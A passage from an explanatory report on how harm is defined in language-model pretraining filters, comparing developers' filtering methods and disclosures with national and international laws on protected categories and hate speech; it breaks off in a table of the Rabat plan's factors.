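# Whose definition of harm is built into pretraining filters, and how it should be chosen

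## How training text is filtered and where a definition of harm comes in

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A pretraining filter is a rule or program that removes documents, sentences or whole sources from that collection before training. Much of the removed text is spam or duplication, but developers also remove text they regard as harmful, such as racist abuse or pornography. To do that, they need a definition of harm and often a list of the groups the filter should protect from abuse. Companies, academic researchers and some governments have written such definitions, which differ from each other and from the laws on discrimination and hate speech that legislatures and courts have developed over decades.

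### Where the text comes from

Most pretraining text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been copying web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download the copies. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training text includes Common Crawl and exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers also add code, scientific papers, material from commercial suppliers and text written by other models.

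Filtering removes nearly all of a raw web crawl. Reflection, a company that releases its models for anyone to download, gives unusually full figures in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers started with 245 billion web pages, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion. The general English part came to 100.8 trillion tokens. Deleting near-copies brought that down to 47.0 trillion, rules about features such as document length to 14.9 trillion, and a program trained to judge quality to 6.7 trillion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used collection, is stricter still and keeps 2.1% of its starting pool. The paper's experiments also cast doubt on such heavy filtering, since large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on less filtered text.

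Nearly all of this cutting is meant to improve quality. Harmful text is a small part of the web by comparison. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 2.1 to 4.1% of the pages in common web collections promote some kind of harm. A further 3.4 to 10.6% discuss harmful subjects without promoting them, as a news report or a health guide does. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, want to remove the harmful pages because a model trained on hate speech and misinformation may reproduce both. By their figures, a filter that cannot tell promotion from discussion may delete more harmless pages than harmful ones.

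### The main kinds of filter

The oldest approach is to admit only trusted sources. Google trained BERT, an influential early language model, on Wikipedia and a collection of books and applied no harm filter, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveyed 55 technical reports. In effect, Google let Wikipedia's editors and whoever had chosen the books decide what counted as harmful. The method stopped being practical once models needed trillions of tokens.

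Filtering with a blocklist of words takes little enough computation to run over the whole web. The best-known case is C4, a collection that Google built from Common Crawl. Google took a public list of mostly sexual terms, compiled by staff at the picture agency Shutterstock, and removed text that contained any of them, whatever the context. Such a filter cannot distinguish a page that encourages suicide from a page about preventing it, because both use the same words. A filter produces a false positive when it removes a text that does not meet the definition of harm.

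Developers can also block web addresses, which removes everything on a site without checking individual pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of ELMOD, a German-language model for phones, used UT1, a ready-made list that sorts websites into categories. They dropped sites listed under headings such as adult content, malware, phishing and fake news. Classifying a site as malware is a technical matter, but classifying one as fake news requires the list's compilers to judge what is true. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining still relies on simple rules against particular addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful text.

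Toxicity classifiers are meant to improve on lists. A classifier is a program trained to assign text to a category, usually with a score between 0 and 1. Here the category is toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language. People first label a set of examples, and the program learns to predict how they would label text that nobody has read. The toxicity classifier for Dolma, an openly published collection of text, was trained on the Jigsaw dataset, a large collection of online comments that human raters had marked for toxicity.

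Quality classifiers often involve judgements about harm, even though they appear neutral. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, and discarded web pages that looked too different. Reflection's engineers wrote a prompt telling a language model what counts as good text, had it label several hundred thousand documents, and trained a smaller classifier on the labels. They tested the result on difficult cases, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, so somebody at Reflection had to decide whether such pages were good text. The Chinese retailer JD.com scores safety explicitly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes how the company's models score each document for accuracy, coherence, grammar, safety and several other qualities. The company keeps only documents with a high combined score, so outsiders cannot tell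 whether a missing page was judged badly written or unsafe.

Quality rules can also delete text that developers want. Reflection's engineers ran a standard set over the mathematical, scientific and programming pages they had chosen to keep, and found that it would have deleted 80 to 88% of the tokens.

Lastly, some developers remove text under an internal safety policy, using any of the tools above. Google's report on its Gemini model, which Stranisci and Hardmeier quote, mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". JD.com runs a classifier that detects "policy-prohibited data", but its description of the classifier does not list what the policy prohibits. This approach differs from the others because the definition is the company's own and outsiders may never see it.

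### Four points where somebody decides

People have to supply the definition of harm that each of these tools uses. For a classifier, they do this by listing the harms, naming the groups to protect, labeling the examples from which the program learns, and setting the threshold, the score above which the filter removes a text. Apertus, a model that Swiss universities released in September 2025, is a good example because its report, *Apertus* (2025), describes all four choices.

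The Swiss list of harms has five dimensions. Four cover bias against people based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, and the fifth covers violence and abuse. The Microsoft list, by Mendu and colleagues, also has five categories: hate and violence, "ideological harm" (which includes conspiracy theories and health disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. A page of vaccine disinformation that contains no bias, violence or abuse is therefore harmful under the Microsoft list but not under the Swiss one.

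The same five dimensions also determine which groups the Apertus standard covers. Four of them concern characteristics of people, including race, religion and disability. Lawyers would call these three protected categories, meaning characteristics on which a law or policy forbids discrimination or hatred. The fifth dimension is violence and abuse, so a text that attacks people for a characteristic outside the other four can count against the standard only if it also qualifies as violence or abuse.

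The Apertus team used examples that others had already labeled, mostly from a dataset by the French company PleIAs that scores each text on all five dimensions. Toxic examples were scarce, so the team counted any text with a total score above zero as toxic. This put a text with slight bias on one dimension in the same class as the worst abuse.

Filter builders often borrow another organisation's definition of harm, which can spread that definition widely. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) trained a classifier to reproduce the scores of Perspective API, a Google tool that rates text for toxicity, because usage limits made it impossible to run the tool itself on billions of documents. On 50,000 test documents, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8. Mendu and colleagues instead started with two in-house experts, who labelled 491 web pages. The team used those labels to test and refine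 instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni model, then had the model label three million pages. They trained a filter on about 253,000 of these, so two people's judgments shaped a program that can process the entire web.

The Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. A fixed share is easy to apply, but it ignores how much toxic text each language contains. If the Microsoft estimate that 2.1 to 4.1% of pages are toxic held for the English pages, then 18 to 58% of the pages removed would not be toxic by the Microsoft definition, even if the classifier ranked every page perfectly. This is only a rough guide, because the two teams define toxicity differently.

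The same threshold can have different effects in two programs, because their scores do not share a scale. When Mendu and colleagues tuned existing tools for their comparison, the best cut-off was 0.4 for Perspective API and 0.05 for HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. With those cut-offs, a filter would keep a text that scored 0.3 on Perspective API but remove one that scored 0.3 on HateBERT.

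A filter may also cover only part of the training text. The Apertus team did not apply theirs to code, mathematics or collections of educational text, which they considered clean enough already. Their web collection covers 1,811 languages, and they applied no toxicity filter outside the 20 languages with the most text because they feared too little would remain.

### How a filter differs from later safeguards

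Filtering is one of several stages at which developers address harm. After pretraining, they use example answers and rewards to teach the model how to behave, a stage called post-training. Reflection's post-training covers every harm area in the company's policy. The examples include harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, and innocent requests that look harmful, so that the model learns to refuse some and answer others. In conversations with several turns, the program that scores the model's answers also receives the earlier turns.

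A guardrail is a separate model that checks inputs and outputs while the finished model is in use. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrails and four pretraining filters. One guardrail was Meta's Llama Guard 3, which sorts text into fourteen risk categories drawn from Meta's usage policy. Another, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has a middle label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or on the operator's rules.

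A pretraining filter acts before any user exists, so it can't take into account who is asking or why. A page on lethal drug doses might inform an answer to a nurse or to someone in danger, and the filter must keep or delete it for both. An operator who finds a guardrail too strict can quickly adjust it or switch it off, but the model never learned from a deleted page, and restoring it means training again, at least on the missing material and at worst from the beginning. For Beam, pretraining took nearly four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Meanwhile, every product that runs on the model is affected by the deletion, including products for countries whose law defines harm quite differently.

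The gap can spread to other models because developers reuse each other's text collections. The Apertus team took most of their web text from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, which had already been filtered, and then removed more text with their own filter.

This permanence is also the main attraction of filtering as a safety measure. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, leave out the guardrail and train away some of the model's good behaviour, but it is harder to add knowledge that the model never acquired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, therefore rates filtering as promising for making such models resist tampering. It also lists difficulties: cost, errors, the number of languages on the web, cultural bias in judgements about content, and the fact that a text may be harmful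 in one context and not in another.

### What developers disclose

The Apertus team published its filter code and trained classifiers, so anyone can run them and see what they remove. Few developers do this, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open over time. The reports of 2025 and 2026 support this finding.

Reflection reports many figures on quality but covers harm in a single paragraph. The company removed "not safe for work" content and personal data, and it leaves detection of "individual harms" to future filters. The paragraph contains no definition of "not safe for work" and no threshold. An appendix lists a count of blocked words and the UT1 website category among the signals that the engineers computed for each page. Reflection's post-training covers its whole harm policy, so the company applied a much wider definition of harm to the model's answers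 than to the pretraining text.

The largest developers reveal less. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI named two filtering tools, its Moderation API and "safety classifiers". The Moderation API is a public product with published categories, so a reader could look up what it was built to catch. The GPT-5.6 card of 2026 mentions only the safety classifiers, which "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content", and its one example of such content is sexual material involving a minor. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers filtering in a single clause, which gives "deduplication and classification" as examples of the company's methods.

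According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must now publish a summary of their training content, including how they removed illegal material, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little detail is enough to complete the form. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones. It does not state which of these it used, which kinds of illegal content it looked for, or which groups its filters protect.

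Such vague wording is common. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Irish research group AIAL graded most of the summaries it found at C for transparency. It objected in particular to companies saying they "may use" a measure against illegal content. Only one of the summaries came from a Chinese developer. So for most leading models, an outsider can tell that a harm filter exists but can seldom find out what it counts as harm.

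## Protected categories: which groups the law names

The Apertus filter covers four protected categories, which lawyers also call grounds. Governments and courts have drawn up lists of such categories since the 1940s, so a developer who wants to follow the law has many lists to choose from.

The choice of protected groups can matter more than the rest of a hate speech definition. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) collects eleven definitions of hate speech from Canadian law and the rules of five social media platforms. Canada's Criminal Code covers only the gravest conduct, such as promoting genocide. The other definitions describe similar behaviour and differ mainly in which groups they protect. Most of the platforms protected at least one group that the others left out, and the less common groups included veterans and people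 with serious diseases.

### Three uses of a list

Legal systems use protected categories for three purposes. Guarantees of equality before the law bar the state, including legislatures, courts and tax offices, from treating people worse because of a listed characteristic. Non-discrimination law also binds private employers, landlords and shops. Hate speech law binds anyone who speaks or publishes.

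A country's discrimination law and its hate speech law can protect different groups. Britain's Equality Act 2010 names nine characteristics that employers and businesses must not hold against people, including age, disability and pregnancy. In England and Wales, the offences of stirring up hatred cover only three: race, religion and sexual orientation. An employer who rejects an applicant for being disabled therefore breaks the Equality Act, but someone who publishes a tract urging hatred of disabled people does not commit a stirring-up offence. Other offences might apply. Scotland's separate hate crime law does cover disability.

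The gap is wider in the United States, where federal law has a long list of protected categories for employment but none for speech, because it has no general hate speech offence. Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 countries in *HATEPRISM* and found that only the United States tolerates hate speech. Singapore, by contrast, restricted speech about race and religion for decades before its parliament passed a general law against discrimination by private employers in January 2025.

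### The international lists

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principles. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966 turned many of them into binding treaty law, and the racial discrimination convention of 1965 deals with race alone. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Framework Decision 2008/913 requires member states to criminalize certain kinds of racist and xenophobic speech. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022) is a non-binding recommendation to the governments of a larger group of European countries.

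| Text | Use | Categories named | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, article 2 | Enjoyment of all the rights in the Declaration | Race, colour, national or social origin, birth, sex, language, religion, opinion (political or other), property | Open |
| ICCPR, article 26 | Equality before the law and protection from discrimination | The same as the Universal Declaration | Open |
| ICCPR, article 20 | Hateful speech | Nationality, race, religion | Closed |
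| Racial discrimination convention, article 1 | All three uses | Race, colour, descent, national or ethnic origin | Closed |
| EU Charter, article 21 | Discrimination by EU institutions, and by states applying EU law | Sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age, sexual orientation | Open |
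| EU Framework Decision 2008/913 | Hateful speech, as a crime | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Closed |
| Council of Europe Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16 | Hateful speech of every degree | Race, colour, language, religion, nationality, national or ethnic origin, age, disability, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation | Open |

A closed list protects only the categories it names. An open list adds words such as "or other status" that let courts extend it. The Council of Europe's definition is open because it puts "such as" before the first category.

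The groups the ICCPR names depend on each article's purpose. Article 26 forbids discrimination based on sex or political opinion, but article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred only when the hatred is national, racial or religious. A government can therefore permit incitement against women without violating article 20.

The Council of Europe's speech list is much longer than the EU's, probably because the EU decision deals only with crimes, while the Council's recommendation also covers less serious speech. Slides by INACH (2022), a network of organisations that work against online hate, set out the recommendation's three levels: speech that criminal law prohibits, speech subject to civil or administrative law, and offensive speech that calls for other responses. A government can therefore put age on such a list without making jokes about pensioners a crime.

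### Nine countries compared

The next table gives the main national lists of protected categories, using federal law for the United States and Canada. Where the rules for jobs and services differ, it gives the rules for jobs.

| Country | Equality before the law | Jobs and services | Hateful speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Fourteenth Amendment names none; courts decide. Open | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (from 40), disability, genetic information. Closed | No general offence and no list |
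| Canada | Race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, disability. Open | The same, plus sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, marital status, family status, genetic characteristics, pardoned conviction. Closed | Race, colour, religion, national or ethnic origin, age, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, disability. Closed |
| United Kingdom | Sex, race, colour, language, religion, political or other opinion, national or social origin, national minority, property, birth (from the European Convention on Human Rights). Open | Great Britain: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation. Closed | England and Wales: race, religion, sexual orientation. Scotland also covers age, disability, transgender identity and variations in sex characteristics.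 Closed |
| Germany | Sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, religious or political opinions, disability. Closed, beside a general equality clause | Race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual identity. Closed | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and "sections of the population". Open |
| India | Religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth. Closed, beside a general equality clause | State jobs: the same, plus descent and residence. Closed. No general law for private employers | Religion, race, place of birth, residence, language, caste or community, "or any other ground whatsoever". Open |
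| South Africa | Race, gender, sex, pregnancy, marital status, ethnic or social origin, colour, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion, conscience, belief, culture, language, birth. Open | The same, plus family responsibility, HIV status and political opinion. Open | Constitution: race, ethnicity, gender, religion. Closed. Equality Act: every ground on which it forbids discrimination. Open |
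| Brazil | Origin, race, sex, colour, age. Open | Sex, origin, race, colour, marital status, family situation, disability, occupational rehabilitation, age. Open | Race, colour, ethnicity, religion, national origin. Closed, but extended by the Supreme Court |
| Japan | Race, creed, sex, social status, family origin. Open, according to the Supreme Court | Nationality, creed, social status; separate laws on sex and disability. Closed | People of foreign origin, and their descendants, living lawfully in Japan. Closed, without penalties |
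| Singapore | Religion, race, descent, place of birth. Closed, beside a general equality clause | Age, nationality, sex, marital status, pregnancy, caregiving responsibilities, race, religion, language ability, disability, mental health conditions. Closed | Race, religion. Closed |

Race or ethnic origin appears in some form in nearly every cell. Sex is common in the first two columns and much rarer in the third. Only India's lists name caste, and none of the speech lists in either table names political opinion. The four Apertus categories are wider than the EU's criminal minimum for speech, which omits gender, sexuality and disability, but narrower than Canada's speech list, which includes age.

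Several of these lists have changed recently or may soon. Singapore's new employment law, which the government plans to bring into force by the end of 2027, leaves out sexual orientation and gender identity. In September 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, voted to propose adding sexual identity to the constitution's equality article, which would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Britain's list kept its wording, but in April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. Transgender people remain protected under the separate category of gender reassignment. If a developer copied the nine British categories into a filter in 2024, the legal meaning of one of them has since changed.

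No legislature wrote these lists with AI training data in mind, although China's government has since put a list into its own rules for such data. Researchers who build hate speech datasets usually do not follow national law either. Only 16% of the dataset papers that Rizwan and colleagues examined were aligned with countries' regulations. A classifier trained on one of the other datasets learns the researchers' categories, regardless of the law where the model is later used.

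### How courts extend a list

Courts have less freedom to add groups to a closed list. In *Chacón Navas v Eurest* (2006), a woman in Spain whose employer had dismissed her while she was off sick argued that EU employment law should protect her. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law's list named disability but not sickness, and that judges could not add sickness by analogy. Singapore's Court of Appeal similarly declined in 2014 to read sexual orientation into a constitutional article that names religion, race, descent and place of birth.

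Judges can still extend a closed list by reading one of its words broadly. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, has discriminated because of sex. The ruling gave gay and transgender workers federal protection although Congress had added nothing to the list.

Brazil's Supreme Court went further by extending a criminal law. Law 7,716 of 1989, the Racism Law, punishes incitement to discrimination based on race, colour, ethnicity, religion or national origin. *The Study of ADO 26/DF and MI 4733* (Assis, Rosa Neto and Borges, 2025) traces how the law came to cover sexuality. In December 2013 the Popular Socialist Party complained to the court that Congress was neglecting a constitutional duty by not acting on bills against homophobia and transphobia. The party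 asked the judges to classify both as racism.

Its argument relied on an earlier case concerning Siegfried Ellwanger, a publisher of antisemitic books. Ellwanger's defence was that Jews are not a race, so antisemitism could not be racism. The court rejected this in 2003, reasoning that human races have no basis in biology and that racism creates "races" by marking a group out as inferior. Reis, in a thesis on the judges' opinions, calls the resulting concept "social race". This meaning allowed the judges to apply the word to gay and transgender people, and in 2019 a majority did so. *The Social Racism* (Cabral, 2023) describes how they placed homophobia and transphobia under article 20 of the Racism Law.

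The government's lawyers had objected that a court could not extend criminal protection in this way. Criminal law normally forbids punishment by analogy, because people must be able to find out in advance what is a crime. A Brazilian who looked up the Racism Law in 2018 would have found nothing about sexuality. The majority answered that it was interpreting an existing word in the law in light of the constitution. Critics found this unconvincing, since few readers in 1989 would have taken "race" to include sexual orientation. The dispute is also about democracy. Assis and colleagues contrast the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that elected representatives should normally settle disagreements about rights, with the Brazilian jurist Luís Roberto Barroso, who accepts that courts may step in when a legislature's inaction defeats the constitution.

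In August 2023 the court went further, voting 9–1 to punish slurs against LGBT people in the same way as racial slurs, with two to five years in prison, according to Catholic News Agency's *Brazil's Supreme Court rules anti-homosexual slurs are punishable by prison*.

A bill in Congress, *Projeto de Lei n° 896, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), would bring misogyny under Brazil's racism law by adding the phrase "condição de mulher", the condition of being a woman (quoted in Correio Braziliense, 2026). The Senate passed it in March 2026, but leaders in the Chamber of Deputies took it off the agenda on 8 July for lack of consensus, according to *Câmara adia votação de projeto que criminaliza a misoginia* (Lopes, 2026). At that point, Brazil treated incitement against gay people as racism but not incitement against women, and the text of the law mentioned neither group.

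South African judges can recognize new grounds more easily, because their constitution forbids discrimination on grounds "including" those it names. The country's Equality Act lets a court accept a new ground if discrimination on it causes or perpetuates systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity, or harms people's equal enjoyment of their rights as seriously as discrimination on a listed ground would.

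The Social Justice Coalition, a campaign group, used this test against the police, who were giving fewer officers and resources to poor Black areas around Cape Town than to richer ones. The Equality Court found discrimination based on race and also on poverty, which is not on the list. In a 2022 judgment republished by Polity, the Constitutional Court noted that no South African court had found discrimination based on poverty before. Daily Maverick groups poverty with HIV status and citizenship, two unlisted grounds that earlier judges had accepted.

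South African courts also allow claimants to combine grounds. LexBlog's *Mahlangu and Another v Minister of Labour and Others* discusses a 2020 case in which Sylvia Mahlangu argued that the law had discriminated against her mother, a domestic worker, on grounds of race and gender together. The Constitutional Court also considered social status, which the constitution does not list. A filter that scores race and gender separately, as the Apertus filter does, has no category for abuse aimed specifically at Black women, although it can add the two scores.

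An open list protects further groups only if whoever interprets it decides to include them, and in many countries that is a court with little independence from the government. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, decided in *Toonen v Australia* (1994) that "sex" in the treaty includes sexual orientation. Yet Uganda and other countries have argued that international law permits discrimination against gay people because the texts are ambiguous, according to the WORLD Policy Analysis Center's *Constitutional Equal Rights Across Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity*.

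The speech lists in the two tables are closed more often than the others, probably mainly because of the ban on punishment by analogy. Germany is an exception, since its incitement law protects "sections of the population", and in 2020 a court in Cologne held that these include women. Filters resemble the closed lists. A classifier may generalise to groups missing from its training labels, but unpredictably, and nobody can bring a case to have a new category added.

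### How many constitutions name each category

The WORLD Policy Analysis Center, a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has read the constitutions of all 193 UN member states. The table combines the center's counts for June 2024, from *WORLD Constitutions 2024* (2025), with the 2017 shares from its earlier fact sheet, *How Constitutions Around the World Address the Rights to Equality* (2020).

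| Category | Constitutions guaranteeing equality, 2024 | Share, 2024 | Share, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 166 | 86% | 85% |
| Religion | 150 | 78% | 78% |
| Race or ethnicity | 147 | 76% | 76% |
| Social class | 115 | 60% | 59% |
| Foreign national origin | 114 | 59% | no figure |
| Language | 85 | 44% | no figure |
| Disability | 61 | 32% | 27% |
| Being a non-citizen | 43 | 22% | 22% |
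| Being stateless | 17 | 9% | 8% |
| Sexual orientation | 11 | 6% | 5% |
| Gender identity | 5 | 3% | 3% |

The share of constitutions that name each group changed little over seven years, except for disability. Well over half of all constitutions name social class, which may surprise readers who know AI harm taxonomies. The Apertus filter has no category for it. The dataset has no separate counts for age, political opinion or caste.

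These figures understate legal protection in some countries and overstate it in others. The group's *Constitutions 2024 Data Dictionary* (2025) explains that the researchers counted only explicit guarantees in constitutional texts, not case law. Canada's constitution therefore does not count as protecting sexual orientation, although the country's Supreme Court has held since 1995 that it does. A further 162 constitutions promise equality in general terms without mentioning sexual orientation or gender identity, which leaves the matter to judges. The figures overstate protection where governments break their promises, because the researchers did not measure compliance and so counted North Korea's constitution on the same terms as Norway's.

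The counts also cover only equality, the first of the three uses. The 86% for sex is therefore not evidence that most countries punish hatred of women, and the tables above suggest that many do not.

### Why some characteristics and not others

Courts and scholars have offered four main reasons for protecting a characteristic. The oldest in the case law is political powerlessness. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges should look harder at laws directed against "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may fail to protect them. For example, a majority has less reason to repeal a bad tax if only a despised minority pays it.

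Bruce Ackerman's *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985) argues that groups that are visible and live close together often organise well, while people who are scattered or can hide their membership, such as the poor or, at that time, gay people, may have less influence. A group also usually needs some power to get onto a list of protected categories. South Africa was the first country to protect sexual orientation in its constitution, and the WORLD Policy Analysis Center attributes this partly to activists who had tied their cause to the wider struggle for equality after apartheid. In Ecuador, activists worked with feminist groups and trade unions. Groups without such allies may be the ones that most need protection.

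Immutability is the idea that people should not suffer for something they did not choose and cannot change. Four justices relied on it in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), when they compared sex to race as an accident of birth. Immutability alone cannot explain which groups the law protects, because it would include height and eye colour, which nobody chooses, and exclude religion, which people can change.

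Under the principle of fundamental choice, which fills the second gap, the law should also protect choices so central to a person's life that nobody should have to give them up to get a job or avoid abuse. Canada's Supreme Court combined the two ideas in *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999), holding that an unlisted ground qualifies if people cannot change it, or could do so only at an unacceptable cost to their identity. Someone then has to decide which choices are that important. British courts, for example, have accepted ethical veganism as a protected belief but rejected support for a football club.

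The last reason is a history of persecution. It explains why lists differ between countries, because drafters tend to name the groups whose mistreatment they know about. It works poorly for groups that are new to a country, and it gives little guidance on how much persecution is enough to justify protection. The US Supreme Court considered history and powerlessness in *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973) when it refused to give poor people special constitutional protection. The South African judges in the policing case considered dignity and disadvantage, and reached the opposite conclusion about poverty.

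These reasons apply to caste about as well as they do to race. People are born into a caste, and conversion or emigration often fails to free them from it. Members of the castes once called untouchable have suffered centuries of exclusion and violence. Their powerlessness is the most debatable point, since India reserves seats in parliament for these castes and some have strong parties of their own. Even so, few lists outside South Asia mention caste. The UN committee that monitors the racial discrimination convention has said since 2002 that "descent" includes caste, which India's government disputes. The British parliament voted in 2013 to require ministers to add caste to the Equality Act, but in 2018 the government decided to leave the matter to the courts. Caste is probably left out because most of the lists come from places where it was not a political issue, and no theory of protection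 accounts for the omission.

The case for protecting religion rests on its being a fundamental choice, and persecution strongly supports it. Powerlessness fits badly as a reason, because most lists protect majority faiths too. British law covers Christians as well as Muslims, just as it covers men as well as women. Such lists name a characteristic and protect everybody who has some version of it. Other lists name a group. Japan's speech law protects people of foreign origin and not the Japanese majority, and American age discrimination law protects only workers aged 40 and over. Anyone who writes a harm taxonomy must also choose between naming a characteristic and naming a group. A definition based on "religion" covers abuse of a country's largest church, while one based on "religious minorities" does not, and requires a different list of minorities for every country.

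Age is the weakest case of the four. Nobody can change their age, but almost everyone passes through the same stages, so a majority that mistreats the old will later face the same treatment. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the US Supreme Court used this argument to uphold compulsory retirement at 50 for police officers. It added that older people had not faced a history of discrimination comparable to that of racial minorities. Older people also have political power as voters. Employment laws commonly list age because employers often use it as a poor substitute for judging ability. That reason has little to do with speech, and only a few speech laws, such as Canada's, list age.

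Political opinion has a strong claim to protection because it can be as central to a person's identity as religion, and because twentieth-century governments killed people for it in enormous numbers. The Universal Declaration, the ICCPR and the EU Charter all name it as a ground of discrimination. But opinions change, and the people who hold a given one may be running the country. When states negotiated the Genocide Convention in 1948, they dropped political groups from the draft, partly because membership seemed too fluid. A stronger objection to protecting political opinion in rules on speech is that democratic politics consists largely of attacking other people's opinions, often rudely. Among the groups most often targeted in the posts that Luo and colleagues' legal experts judged to be hate speech, only those defined by political belief lacked protection under some of the eleven definitions.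 A developer who used the Universal Declaration's list to define hate speech for a filter would risk deleting a good deal of ordinary political argument along with racist text.

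## Speech restrictions: what the law forbids saying

Even after a speech law names the groups it protects, someone must decide how hostile or dangerous a statement has to be before the state may punish it. American courts will convict a person for urging violence only if it is about to happen. Russian courts can fine a person for handing out a leaflet praising gay couples. The laws are easiest to compare by the harm each is meant to prevent, starting with the narrowest.

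### Imminent violence

In the summer of 1964, Clarence Brandenburg, who led a branch of the Ku Klux Klan in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati reporter to film a rally. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

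Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Teaching that violence is morally justified, or even necessary, remains legal. The court applied the timing requirement strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Gregory Hess had shouted, as police cleared a street during an anti-war protest, that the demonstrators would take it later. The court overturned his conviction because "later" was not imminent. The author of a book or web page seldom knows when anyone will read it, so published text rarely meets this test.

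American law has other exceptions to free speech, such as threats, defamation of individuals, and face-to-face insults likely to start a fight. When the United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992, it entered a reservation that article 20 did not require it to restrict speech protected by its constitution.

### Incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence

Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred based on nationality, race or religion when it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. (It also requires them to prohibit propaganda for war.) The incitement rule covers a much wider range of consequences than Brandenburg does. Someone who urges landlords to turn away Roma tenants is inciting discrimination, even if nobody is in physical danger.

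The treaty leaves "hatred" and "incitement" undefined, and governments have interpreted them very differently. In 2011 and 2012 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, consulted some 45 experts at workshops on four continents. The experts adopted their conclusions as the Rabat Plan of Action, which appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan recommends definitions by the campaign group ARTICLE 19, which describe hatred as an intense and irrational emotion of "opprobrium, enmity and detestation" and require incitement to create an imminent risk for members of the targeted group. The imminence requirement brings article 20 closer to the American rule on timing, although article 20 still covers more kinds of harm.

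### The three-part test for any restriction

A government that restricts speech, under article 20 of the United Nations covenant or for any other reason, must meet the conditions in article 19. Lawyers usually divide these conditions into legality, legitimate aim and necessity.

Legality means that a published law must describe the forbidden speech precisely enough for people to know in advance what they may say, and must not let officials decide as they please. The permitted aims are to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A government can't add other aims, such as sparing a president embarrassment.

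Necessity is usually the hardest condition to meet. Under the United Nations Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 of 2011, a government must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat, choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and ensure that the benefit is in proportion to the loss of free expression. The committee applied this test in two Canadian cases. It rejected a ban on commercial signs in English because Quebec could have protected the French language in other ways. In the other case, a teacher who had published attacks on a religious community was transferred to a job outside the classroom, and the committee accepted the transfer because children of that faith attended schools in the district.

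The committee decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar three-part test under a different treaty, but gives governments a "margin of appreciation", or some room to judge what their own society needs. This margin is often wide on religion and morals, so the two bodies can reach different conclusions about the same law.

### The six Rabat factors

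For criminal cases, the Rabat plan proposes that courts examine six factors.

| Factor | What a court asks | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What were the social and political tensions when the person spoke? | The moment |
| Speaker | What standing does the speaker have with this audience? | The speaker and the audience |
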